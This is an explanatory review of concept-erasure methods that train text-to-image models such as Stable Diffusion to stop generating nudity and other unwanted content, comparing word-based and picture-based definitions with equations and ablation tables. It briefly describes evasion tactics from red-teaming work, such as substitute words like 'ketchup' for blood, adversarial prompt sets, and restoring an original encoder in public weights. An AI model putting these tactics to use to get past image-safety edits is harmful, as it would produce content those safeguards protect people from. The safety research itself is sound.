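# Training image generators to avoid unsafe content by visual features instead of prompt wording

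## How a prompt becomes an image, and three ways to define an unsafe concept

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned pictures from the web, and since the collections include pornography and violence, the models can produce both. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter prompts and finished images. Filtering works less well once the model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filters. This is the case for Stable Diffusion, which is used in much of the research in this field. Researchers have therefore tried concept erasure, which means changing the model itself so that it no longer generates a chosen concept.

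Most erasure methods define the concept to be removed in words, using a keyword such as "nudity" or a list of prompts. Other wordings can still produce the same picture, and nobody can list them all. Visually defined methods instead use images, or features computed from images or from a model's internal representation of them. These methods plausibly work better when a user writes in an unexpected way or in another language, but they may also remove harmless content that looks similar. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how a prompt becomes an image.

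### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) applied this process to compressed images instead of pixels, and Stable Diffusion follows their design.

In training, an encoder network first compresses each picture into a latent, a smaller block of numbers used in the remaining steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, one forty-eighth as many. The design was meant to reduce computation, because training a strong model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days, much of it spent on detail too fine for anyone to notice.

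The training program then mixes random noise into the latent. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, write the mixture in a standard form:

noisy value = √α × clean value + √(1 − α) × noise

Here α sets how much of the picture remains, and it falls as the noise level rises. For example, if α = 0.64 and the noise drawn for a number in the latent is 0.5, a clean value of 1.0 becomes 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The network receives the 1.1, the other noisy numbers and the noise level, and must estimate the 0.5. A perfect estimate would recover the clean value, since (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of the estimate over a huge number of pictures and every noise level.

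Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times. A decoder network then turns the final latent into pixels in one pass. The arithmetic above also gives a rough estimate of the finished image partway through, which some safety methods use to inspect the image before generation ends.

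### Where the text enters

A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, vectors arranged so that similar meanings lie close together. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 every prompt becomes 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. They reach the noise-predicting network through its cross-attention layers, which compute

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

The queries Q come from the image latent, one for each position in the picture. The keys K and values V come from the text vectors, and d is the number of entries in each query. The layer scores every query against every key, turns each query's scores into weights that sum to one, and gives each position a weighted mix of the values. A patch where a dog is forming can therefore draw mostly on the vector for "dog".

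Self-attention layers do the same arithmetic, but their queries, keys and values all come from the image latent. They relate parts of the picture to each other, such as one side of a face to the other. *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls these layers "vision-only" and builds its method on them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. Self-attention contributed car features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word. "Vision-only" fairly describes a self-attention layer's direct input, but it is a little too strong for the whole process, because the latent has usually passed through cross-attention already and carries traces of the prompt.

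The split is also specific to older models. Stable Diffusion 3 joins text and image into one sequence and runs self-attention over all of it, as *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) describes. Flux has no separate cross-attention layers either, although *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that Flux's attention maps still vary linearly with the text embeddings. Z-Image processes text and image in a single stream, and *Z-Erase* (2026) found that applying earlier erasure methods to it directly made image generation collapse. Results that depend on editing the image layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore not carry over to current models.

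### Guidance

Text-to-image models commonly strengthen the effect of the prompt with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program now and then replaces the caption with an empty one. A single network thereby learns to make two noise estimates, a conditional prediction with the prompt and an unconditional prediction without it. At each generation step the program computes both and combines them:

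combined prediction = unconditional + scale × (conditional − unconditional)

Suppose that for one number in the latent the unconditional prediction is 0.20 and the conditional prediction is 0.30. At a typical scale of 7.5 the combined prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. The step exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, which is the same thing with a scale of 1 + w.)

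A small change in the unconditional prediction can have a large effect on the combined value. If an edit to the model raised the unconditional prediction from 0.20 to 0.25 and left the conditional prediction unchanged, the combined value for the same prompt would fall from 0.95 to 0.625. In practice, an edit to shared weights, including those in self-attention, will normally shift both predictions because one network makes them.

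### Erasure by a word

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, reverses the guidance formula and trains the model to match the result. The method is old, but later work still uses it as a baseline, and it is the clearest example of defining an unsafe concept by words.

ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. The second copy generates a partly denoised latent from the prompt "nudity". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the word and once without, and a formula turns the two predictions into a training target:

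target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

With the earlier numbers and a strength η of 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The program adjusts the second copy so that, given the word "nudity", it predicts 0.10 where the original predicted 0.30. After 1,000 such updates, the word pushes the image away from what it used to produce. The procedure uses no outside pictures, so "nudity" here means whatever the original model associates with the word.

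Gandikota and colleagues tested this on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts, many of which mention nothing explicit. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the edited model produced 134, a reduction of 83%. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but accuracy on ordinary objects, as judged by an image classifier, fell by 34%, compared with 7% at η = 1.

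A word can evoke only part of a concept. Erasing "church" tended to remove the crosses but keep the building, and a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the edited model's images, down from 73.8% before the edit. Erasing one phrase can also weaken others. The original model drew the Eiffel Tower in 79 of 100 images when prompted for it by name. After erasure of five paraphrases, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", the edited models drew it in 38 on average.

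ESD has two versions, one that edits the cross-attention layers and one that edits everything else in the noise-predicting network. In the SafeGen paper, Li and colleagues describe ESD as an edit to cross-attention. But Gandikota and colleagues used the other version for nudity, reasoning that nudity must disappear even when the prompt does not mention it. How a method defines a concept is therefore separate from which layers it changes, and a method can edit image layers while still using a word to define the concept.

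Later erasure methods have not solved this problem. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five methods on five kinds of content, found that they are still unreliable when a prompt refers to the erased concept indirectly. After erasure, the models also often failed to draw harmless things that look like the erased concept.

### Images, classifiers and regions

The most direct visual definition is a set of example images. But a single unsafe image also contains a face, a background and a style of photography, and training the model away from the whole image would damage its ability to generate all of these. In their DUO method, Park and colleagues therefore pair each unsafe image with a safe version that is otherwise as similar as possible. The difference between the two shows what to remove. SafeGen pairs explicit images with censored copies for the same purpose.

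A definition based on images can still depend on words. DUO generates its unsafe images from a prompt that names the concept. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses examples generated by the model itself, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses the template "a photo of" followed by the concept's name. The training signal then comes from the images, but the choice of images still depends on a word, and the images a model generates for "nudity" may not cover everything a person would call explicit.

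A second option is a classifier that scores how unsafe images or latents are. *InGuard* (2026) runs one during generation and stops the process when an intermediate latent appears unsafe. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the score as a training signal instead. An ordinary image classifier cannot be applied directly to half-finished latents because it was not trained on such noisy data. The reinforcement-learning method therefore estimates the clean latent first, then scores that estimate with a small probe trained to imitate a slower pipeline that decodes the latent and checks the resulting image.

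Ho and Salimans observed that steering generation with a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier. They were concerned about inflated quality scores, but the same concern seems to apply to safety training, where a model might learn to satisfy the detector while still producing objectionable images.

A definition that uses a classifier is not necessarily visual. For example, the classifier in *CGCE* (2025) takes only two text embeddings, one of the user's prompt and one of the concept's name.

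The remaining option is to define an unsafe concept as a region of embedding space. A developer collects embeddings of unsafe material, computes the directions they share, and treats whatever lies along those directions as unsafe. *SAFREE* (2024) does this with text, projecting a prompt's vectors away from an unsafe region before generation starts. The region comes from a list of keywords, and in *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured how much the choice of keywords matters. They assembled 30 terms for each of seven unsafe categories, computed regions from two separate samples of a category's terms, and compared the angles between them. Small samples gave regions that pointed in different directions, and larger samples brought them closer. They concluded that the geometry reflects the list of terms as much as the unsafe meaning. A region computed from text embeddings is therefore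 still a definition by words, though a smoother one than a keyword list, and computing the region from image embeddings instead would make the definition visual.

### How researchers score the results

Tests of nudity erasure mostly rely on NudeNet, an automatic detector. According to its package listing, PyPI's *NudeNet*, it labels each body part it detects as covered or exposed, with a confidence score and a box around the part. Researchers decide which labels count and how high the score must be. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) treats an image as nude when any exposed part scores above 0.45. The labels include a bare belly, so a count of "exposed parts" can include fairly mild pictures, and the detector also makes obvious mistakes.

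Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that still produce the erased concept, so a lower rate is safer. The rate means little without the name of the attack. In its own tests, SAFREE had a rate of 0.114 against Ring-A-Bell, a published set of adversarial prompts, and 0.585 against MMA-Diffusion, another such set.

Removal rate is the percentage drop in detected body parts relative to the unedited model. In one SafeGen test, the count fell from 4,533 to 27, a removal rate of 99.4%. Because the measure counts parts, an image that goes from four exposed parts to one counts as a 75% removal even though it is still explicit.

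The other measures mostly concern harmless images. FID, introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), measures the distance between the distributions of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and reference images, so a lower score is better. FID scores are useful for comparisons within one study but less so across studies. For the same unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues report 14.50 and Li and colleagues 20.05, using different sets of everyday captions. Erasure can even improve FID. ESD scored 13.68, better than the original model, perhaps because the reference photographs contain no nudity. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) prefers a newer distance, CMMD, which it describes as steadier and closer to human judgment.

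CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. It is the similarity between their embeddings in CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for judging captions. A higher score is better for harmless prompts, but some researchers treat a low score on unsafe prompts as a sign of safety. A broken image can also score low, so a low score alone is weak evidence of safety.

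LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), compares two images through the features of a deep network, calibrated on human judgments of similarity. A low value means the images look alike. Researchers often use it to compare the original and edited models' outputs for the same prompt and starting noise. A high value is desirable if the prompt asks for the erased concept, but is a sign of damage otherwise.

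## The argument for pictures over words, and the arguments against it

The argument for defining unsafe content visually is that no list of phrasings covers every way to request it, so a training signal taken from the picture itself should be harder to evade by rewording the prompt.

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop generating people who smoke. One edit trains the model on the phrases "smoking", "cigarette" and "cigar", and another trains it on 500 photographs of smokers.

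| Invented prompt | Uses a training phrase? | Result resembles the training photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| a man smoking a cigarette | Yes | Yes |
| a detective with a glowing paper stick between his lips | No | Yes |
| une femme qui fume | No | Yes |
| a woodcut of a man smoking a cigarette | Yes | Only partly |
| a teacher holding white chalk near her mouth | No | Yes, but it is harmless |

The paper stick and the French sentence favour the photographs. The woodcut and the chalk favour the phrases.

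### Does the argument hold?

People are certainly good at finding new phrasings. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, in which 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. Some wrote "ketchup" where they wanted blood, and some exploited the models' tendency to ignore words such as "nothing" and "never". The words most strongly associated with sexually explicit images included "illustration", "digital" and the names of several illustrators, which no list of terms for nudity would contain. (One participant supplied more than a third of the submissions. The organisers kept only a sample of these, but the word list may still reflect a few people's habits.)

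The organisers also ran automatic safety classifiers on the prompts and the images. Among 805 sexually explicit cases, the text classifiers flagged 21.4% of the prompts people judged unsafe, while the image classifiers flagged 99.5% of the images people judged unsafe. This evidence is indirect, because an erased model is not a filter, but it suggests that explicit content is much easier to recognise in an image than in a prompt.

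It is less clear that an edit affects only its training phrases. Similar phrases have similar embeddings, so an edit to one normally affects others, as the Eiffel Tower experiment showed. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how far a concept extends by adding random noise to the embedding of "nudity". At a noise ratio of 0.3, Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced 91 unsafe images out of 100, and at 0.5 it produced 48. The concept therefore covers a sizeable region around that embedding, and an edit at the centre may not reach the edges. *EraseAnything++* calls the return of an erased concept through synonyms "concept recovery".

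An edit trained on pictures can still depend on wording. If every unsafe picture in training has the same caption, the network could learn to avoid those pictures only when the prompt uses that caption. Whether the training carries over to other phrasings probably depends on which layers it changes and which prompts accompany the pictures.

### What example pictures miss

Image coverage, like text coverage, may be incomplete. A set of photographs may contain no drawings, unusual poses or odd camera angles. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found this weakness in image classifiers. They labelled about 10,000 images, some from the web and some AI-generated, and measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On sexual content, two classifiers trained on real-world images scored lower on the AI-generated images than on the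 web images. NudeNet fell from 0.650 to 0.596, and NSFW_Detector from 0.783 to 0.678. Many of the misses were nudity in an artistic style.

To test that explanation, Qu and colleagues took photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly and re-rendered them as oil paintings. Accuracy generally fell as the painterly effect grew stronger. A classifier trained only on AI-generated images showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.692 on web images and 0.815 on generated ones. A diffusion model may generalise from photographs to paintings better than a classifier does, since it can already produce both, but the coverage argument does not guarantee this.

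Some harms also depend on facts outside the picture. The same realistic image of a flood might illustrate a novel or accompany a false news report. Participants in *Adversarial Nibbler* counted an image of a Muslim drinking alcohol as a violation, although such a picture shows only a person with a glass unless something else identifies the person's religion. They labelled 407 images as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the five trust-and-safety raters gave that label to only 3.

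Classifiers also do poorly on hateful images. In *UnsafeBench*, average scores were close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images, but the best score for hateful images was 0.533. GPT-4V, the strongest classifier overall, wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images in the hate category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones. Current models probably recognise hateful symbols better than those of 2024 did, but better recognition would not settle what counts as unsafe. *UnsafeBench*'s three annotators worked from written definitions, yet their agreement score was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

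Pictures also contain people and backgrounds that should survive the edit, which is the reason for using image pairs.

Erasing a concept by keyword can also damage related concepts. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, erased "nudity" by keyword and compared 200 images of each of several other concepts before and after the edit. The edit noticeably damaged "women", "men" and "person" but had little effect on "bamboo". Protecting "person" during training helped more than protecting a neutral phrase. Their method therefore searches at each training step for the concept that the edit disturbs most and keeps the model's output for that concept close to the original. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, say existing methods also suppress the harmless things mentioned in a harmful prompt.

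### Keeping words but using many of them

The most direct reply to the coverage argument is to train on more phrasings. Pham and colleagues do this with Diversified Unlearning, an addition to existing erasure methods that replaces a single keyword with a set of prompts in varied contexts. For methods that train on the model's noise predictions, the loss is

‖edited model(context + target) − original model(context + replacement)‖²

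For example, the edited model's prediction for "Barack Obama waving" should match the original model's prediction for "a man waving". Both prompts include waving, so training is unlikely to damage the model's ability to depict it.

A language model writes the contexts. The researchers generate several images from each prompt and keep the prompt only if a recognition model consistently finds the concept in them. The definition therefore consists of words selected partly for the images they produce.

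Pham and colleagues added this step to five methods, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, Bui and colleagues' adversarial preservation method, UCE (which recalculates cross-attention weights with a formula), and two later methods, AGE and ACE. The table gives each result with a keyword first, then with varied prompts. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Exposed body parts detected on I2P | Ring-A-Bell attack success rate, % | Resemblance to Mario when the prompt omits the name, 0–100 |
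|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 377 → 212 | 66.3 → 22.2 | 48.5 → 59.1 |
| UCE | 253 → 196 | 41.1 → 15.8 | 77.3 → 84.6 |
| Adversarial preservation | 355 → 172 | 54.5 → 39.0 | 38.1 → 33.8 |
| AGE | 300 → 244 | 31.6 → 41.1 | 15.4 → 9.4 |
| ACE | 39 → 49 | 0.0 → 1.1 | 1.4 → 5.3 |

The unedited model had 743 detections on I2P. Varying the prompts takes little effort, and it reduced the count for four of the five methods. For three of those four, it also slightly improved FID on everyday captions.

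These results are limited evidence about new wordings, because every nudity prompt in the training set keeps the word "nudity" and varies only the scene, by adding a subject such as "man" or "portrait". The varied-prompt versions also trained the cross-attention layers, whereas earlier work commonly trained the other layers, so some of the improvement may come from that change.

The Mario column is closer to a real paraphrase test, because the prompt describes the character's appearance without naming him. Three of the five methods did worse there when trained on varied prompts. The test is small, with one description and 200 images, but it gives little support to the idea that more contexts teach a model what a concept looks like. ACE scored 1.4 after training on the keyword alone. Evidently some keyword-based edits can also work on descriptions that never use the keyword, and the choice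 of erasure method can matter more than the number of prompts.

An experiment on erasing five objects at once shows how much an edit's success can depend on the wording of its training prompts. When prompts only named the object, keyword-trained ESD kept it out of an image classifier's top five guesses 93.4% of the time. When prompts also described a setting, this fell to 64.4%. Training on varied prompts raised the rate for prompts with a setting to 86.4% but lowered the rate for prompts that only named the object to 69.2%. Average performance improved, but part of the change was a shift in which prompts the edit handled well.

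One result complicates this explanation for UCE. UCE never samples images, so Pham and colleagues instead mixed the target's embedding (99.9%) with those of related terms (0.1%). When they erased ten celebrities using random noise in place of the related terms, erasure was almost the same (a resemblance score of 2.85 instead of 2.83), but the recognisability of other celebrities rose from 24.40 to 36.95. At least in this method, meaningful variety does not seem to explain the benefit.

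### Changing the text encoder

A second reply is to change how the model reads prompts and leave the image network alone. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains only the text encoder, so that unsafe prompts produce the same kind of vectors as safe ones. It uses 250 pairs of prompts, made by matching each of 50 explicit prompts with five safe ones that mostly keep the person and the setting but put clothes on the person.

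A small discriminator learns to classify each vector as coming from an unsafe or a safe prompt, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that make the discriminator fail. A second loss keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds on one A100 GPU and does not slow generation.

The method rests on a simple bound:

risk on unsafe prompts ≤ risk on safe prompts + ½ × separability

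Risk is the probability that an image contains the concept. Half the separability is the largest difference between the rates at which any one classifier, from a suitable class, flags unsafe and safe prompts. Suppose the best classifier flags 90% of unsafe prompts and 87% of safe ones, a difference of 3 percentage points. If safe prompts produce the concept 1% of the time, unsafe prompts can do so at most 4% of the time.

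The coverage argument also applies to TEA. The bound holds only for the distribution of prompts it describes, and training makes 250 pairs hard to separate, so a prompt in unfamiliar wording might still produce a recognisably unsafe vector. In practice, though, the edit generalised far beyond its training prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average attack success rate over three sets of adversarial prompts fell from 92.58% to 1.14%, although TEA never trained on such prompts. AdvUnlearn, which does train on optimised attack prompts, reached 1.38%. TEA's CLIP score on everyday captions fell slightly, from 31.45 to 30.72.

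One ablation helps explain this. Farashah and colleagues marked the words in each prompt that expressed nudity and aligned only those positions. The attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion was 28.3%, compared with 1.2% when they aligned every position. Self-attention in the text encoder spreads information about a word to other positions, so if only the offending word is edited, the image network can still use the information at those other positions.

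Results on newer models are weaker but still substantial. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average rate fell from 42.79% to 7.49%. When the researchers loaded two of the encoders trained for that model into FLUX.1-dev without further training, the rate fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Detector error seems to account for part of the remainder, since NudeNet flagged some clothed people. On the Ring-A-Bell images, NudeNet counted 48.1% as successful attacks after the edit, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety, counted 16.5%.

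The ease of swapping encoders is also a weakness for public models, because the image network keeps everything it learned and someone with the files could put the original encoder back. Farashah and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who modify the weights.

### What each position predicts

A keyword edit should become less reliable as a paraphrase moves away from the keyword. Diversified Unlearning should handle familiar names in new scenes, but its advantage should shrink when the name disappears, as it did for ESD and UCE in the Mario test. TEA should work wherever the altered encoder turns the paraphrase into something close to a safe prompt. Paraphrasing should not affect a visually defined edit, provided the edit has not become dependent on the training captions. Given TEA's results, the advantage of pictures over words is less clear than the coverage argument alone suggests.

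Prompts in a new language are a harder version of the same test. If the encoder handles the language poorly, the model may not draw the unsafe picture anyway. Text-based edits could fail in languages that the encoder handles well enough for the model to draw the picture but represents differently from the English training prompts. Visual edits should have their clearest advantage in those languages. Neither Pham and colleagues nor Farashah and colleagues report a test in another language.

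For a new visual style, the expected advantage reverses. If TEA turns a request for a nude into a request for a clothed person, it should do so for an engraving as well as for a photograph, whereas an edit trained on photographs may not carry over to engravings. On the I2P prompts, which include artistic and illustrative styles, NudeNet detected only 8 body parts with TEA, over 99% fewer than with the original model. However, Qu and colleagues found that NudeNet misses nudity in artistic images, so the true number may be higher.

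## Words and pictures compared inside one method

It is hard to judge a definition of the unwanted concept by comparing erasure methods, because the methods also differ in their losses, their training data and the layers they change. A better test would keep the method fixed and change only the definition. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* comes closest to such a test. It introduces Co-Erasing, which keeps ESD's training rule but describes the unwanted concept with a word and example pictures together. The paper then removes the word and the pictures in turn and measures what changes.

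The nudity test ran the edited models on prompts from I2P. An automated attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, alters the wording of each prompt to try to bring back the erased concept, and NudeNet checks the resulting images for nudity. The attack success rate here is the share of prompts that produce nudity, either as written or after the attack alters them.

### The case against words alone

Li and colleagues first tested whether giving ESD more words would be enough. They trained it on "nudity" alone and then on lists of four, seven and ten related terms.

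| Measure | 1 word | 4 words | 7 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of prompts as written, % | 20.42 | 11.02 | 4.23 | 3.39 |
| Attack success rate, % | 76.05 | 58.47 | 38.13 | 29.66 |
| FID | 17.29 | 17.22 | 17.52 | 17.83 |
| CLIP score | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.296 |

Li and colleagues concluded that extra words soon stop helping and make harmless images worse, but their results support this only weakly. The attack success rate fell by 18 points, then 20, then 8, so the improvement slowed at the last step but had not stopped. FID rose by 0.54 between one word and ten, which is less than the 0.89 gap between the two scores they report for one-word ESD (17.29 in this test and 18.18 in their main comparison). The small drop in CLIP score may be real. The experiment shows that ten words work far better than one, but not how well a longer list would work.

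In their second diagnostic, Li and colleagues examined the nude images that edited models still produced. They used CLIP to compare these images with the word "nudity" and with pictures that the original model had generated for that word. The images were much closer to the pictures than to the word, and the researchers took this as a sign that pictures better describe what remains of the concept after editing.

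CLIP tends to place texts and images in separate parts of its embedding space, so two images are usually more similar to each other than an image is to its own caption. The unedited model's images of everyday scenes score only about 0.31 against the captions that produced them. The comparison has no control set of unrelated pictures, such as landscapes, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from nudity and how much from both items being images.

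Li and colleagues found that words with no sexual meaning, such as "birth", could lead a model to generate exposed body parts.

### How a picture enters the training

Before training, the original model generates 200 pictures from the prompt "a photo of nudity", and a classifier discards the poor ones. Each training step uses one picture, chosen at random. CLIP's image encoder turns it into an embedding. IP-Adapter, a pretrained add-on that lets Stable Diffusion take a picture as a prompt, then converts that embedding into four vectors of 768 numbers. These have the same length as the 77 vectors that represent a text prompt, so the noise-predicting network can use both.

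A picture generated for "church" also contains trees and sky, and the training should leave those alone. Li and colleagues therefore add a refinement step, which is another attention operation:

refined picture = softmax(QᵣKᵣᵀ / √dᵣ) × Vᵣ

The queries Qᵣ come from the picture, and the keys Kᵣ and values Vᵣ come from the word. In the paper's visualisations for "church", this step picked out the cross and the Gothic windows but not the trees.

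As the formula is written, the refined picture is a hybrid of picture and word, because it mixes the encoded word's vectors in proportions set by the picture. For example, if the encoded word consisted of just two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the picture gave them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the refined picture would be (0.7, 0.3).

The network runs its usual cross-attention on the text, runs a second operation of the same form on the picture, and adds the results:

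picture part = softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) × V′

output = text part + picture part

The queries Q are the same in both operations. The picture's keys K′ and values V′ have their own weights, which IP-Adapter supplies. Training then applies ESD's reversed guidance to the combined description:

target = unconditional − η × (prediction with word and picture − unconditional)

In the earlier example, the unconditional prediction was 0.20 and the word raised it to 0.30, so the target for η = 1 was 0.10. If the word and a picture together raised the prediction to 0.36, the target would be 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. Training therefore pushes the model further from a concept when the inputs evoke that concept more strongly.

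After training, the developer removes the picture branch, and the model takes text prompts as before. But the training corrected predictions made with a picture present, while users supply only text. The correction has to carry over through the weights used in both cases, and the loss does not guarantee that it will.

### Removing one part at a time

For nudity, the ablation gave these results:

| Training signal | Success of prompts as written, % | Attack success rate, % | FID | CLIP score |
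|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only (ESD) | 20.42 | 76.05 | 17.29 | 0.302 |
| Word and unrefined pictures | 4.30 | 32.60 | 22.98 | 0.301 |
| Refined pictures, no word prompt | 4.24 | 27.12 | 24.56 | 0.302 |
| Word and refined pictures (Co-Erasing) | 0.85 | 16.96 | 18.77 | 0.302 |

Adding unrefined pictures to the word, with nothing else changed, lowered the attack success rate by 43 points, by far the largest change in the table, and worsened FID by 5.7. Evidently the correction carries over to text prompts, but the model also unlearns some of the other things the pictures contain.

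Refining those pictures then lowered the attack success rate by another 16 points and recovered 4.2 points of FID, apparently because the targeting was better.

The last two rows differ only in whether the word is also used as a text prompt. Including the text prompt cut the attack success rate by 10 points and improved FID by 5.8. The version without the text prompt still depends on the word, because the refinement step builds its output from the encoded word. Li and colleagues' most purely visual version used only unrefined pictures. It had the worst FID, 25.82, and let through 5.08% of unmodified prompts, about as many as the versions with only one of the two additions.

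The word prompt and the refinement also seem to work better together. Compared with using unrefined pictures alone, adding the word improved FID by 2.8 and refining the pictures improved it by 1.3, but doing both improved it by 7.1.

CLIP scores were almost identical throughout, so the images still matched their captions. The damage therefore seems to be in how the images look and how varied they are.

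These results make a good case for adding pictures to a single word, but developers can also use more words. ESD with ten words reached 29.66% at an FID of 17.83, which beats one word plus unrefined pictures on both measures. The full method was 13 points safer than ten words, with an FID 0.9 worse. That advantage is real but smaller than the fall from 76% suggests, and it required 200 pictures and the refinement step. Li and colleagues did not combine pictures with the ten-word list, so their results don't show whether pictures still help when the verbal definition is good.

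The comparison may also be flawed, because the tests probably used different sets of prompts. The word-only rates correspond to 29 and 108 successes out of 142 prompts, while the rates for refined pictures and for the longer word lists fit a total of 118 prompts. If those 118 prompts were among the 142, ESD's attack success rate on them was at least 71%, so the pictures would still account for a large drop.

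Li and colleagues repeated the ablation on four other concepts. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent, then FID.

| Concept | Word only | Unrefined pictures only | Word and unrefined pictures | Refined pictures only | Word and refined pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 32 / 18.71 | 2 / 28.75 | 2 / 27.19 | 2 / 17.31 | 2 / 17.40 |
| Parachute | 54 / 21.40 | 28 / 28.08 | 30 / 23.58 | 20 / 27.97 | 8 / 17.03 |
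| Church | 60 / 19.42 | 24 / 33.62 | 16 / 22.43 | 20 / 23.46 | 6 / 21.15 |
| Tench (a fish) | 36 / 17.36 | 30 / 31.28 | 0 / 29.45 | 18 / 22.73 | 4 / 18.34 |

The rates move in steps of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per concept, so small differences mean little. The results broadly match those for nudity. Every version with pictures resisted the attack better than the word alone, and unrefined pictures by themselves always gave the worst FID. Adding the word prompt to refined pictures improved FID for the three objects but made no difference for Van Gogh's style.

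The ablations therefore support the conclusion that pictures make the erasure more robust, and that words, whether as a prompt or through the refinement step, repair much of the damage pictures do to harmless images. FID on everyday captions measures this repair only coarsely, since few of those captions involve anything that resembles the erased concept. Co-Erasing may be less precise than ESD on harmless concepts that look like the erased one. *Beyond Text Prompts* erased "gun" with each method and measured a preservation score for cameras of 39.68% with Co-Erasing and 68.25% with ESD.

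### Which pictures, and how many

The pictures in these tests came from the model itself. Li and colleagues also tried real explicit images, taken from a public dataset:

| Source of the pictures | Success of prompts as written, % | Attack success rate, % | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 14.40 | 33.90 | 23.89 | 0.305 |
| Generated by the model | 0.85 | 16.96 | 18.77 | 0.302 |

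The generated images worked better than the real ones, even though real images are more varied and should cover more of the concept. Li and colleagues' explanation is that generated images show exactly how the model represents nudity, and a plot of the two sets shows that they overlap only partly. This is plausible, but the generated set was also cleaner, because every image came from one simple prompt and a classifier had removed the bad ones. Real images with the same framing and filtering might have done better. Even so, developers cannot assume that real examples will work as well as the model's own.

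Training on pictures generated from one phrase can still miss parts of an object. When Li and colleagues erased objects from a model, it sometimes still generated parts of them. They suspected that these parts were not strongly associated with the object's name, so the parts never appeared in the training pictures and training never removed them.

They tried 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 pictures for nudity and judged that 200 gave the best balance between safety and image quality. They used 50 for the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso. *Bi-Erasing* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2025) found a similar trend with a related method, which trains on pictures of unsafe content together with pictures of safe alternatives. When the number of pictures rose from 10 to 200, the share of nude images on five simple prompts fell from 43.6% to 18%, with the largest drop between 10 and 50.

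Generating 200 pictures takes about three minutes on one consumer graphics card, but training on them takes longer. In a timing test, *Beyond Text Prompts* recorded 121 minutes for Co-Erasing and 44 for ESD.

### Adding pictures to other erasure methods

If pictures supply something that words lack, they should also help methods other than ESD. Li and colleagues added pictures to two such methods. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each generation step away from a text description of unsafe content, without changing the model's weights. MACE edits the weights and aims to erase many concepts at once. The table shows each method with and without pictures, alongside ESD for comparison. The Ring-A-Bell column covers three versions of that adversarial prompt set.

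| Method | Exposed body parts detected on I2P | Ring-A-Bell attack success rates, % | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 125 → 22 | – | 20.17 → 21.15 |
| ESD | 43 → 4 | 47, 52, 42 → 18, 22, 22 | 18.18 → 18.77 |
| MACE | 36 → 9 | 4, 2, 0 → 0, 0, 0 | 17.13 → 17.12 |

The SLD result is perhaps the most informative, because SLD involves no training. The pictures simply join the text in the description that the model steers away from, and detections fell by 82%. The gain therefore does not depend on ESD's training rule. (In this version the pictures have to stay in use during generation, so anyone running the model can leave them out.)

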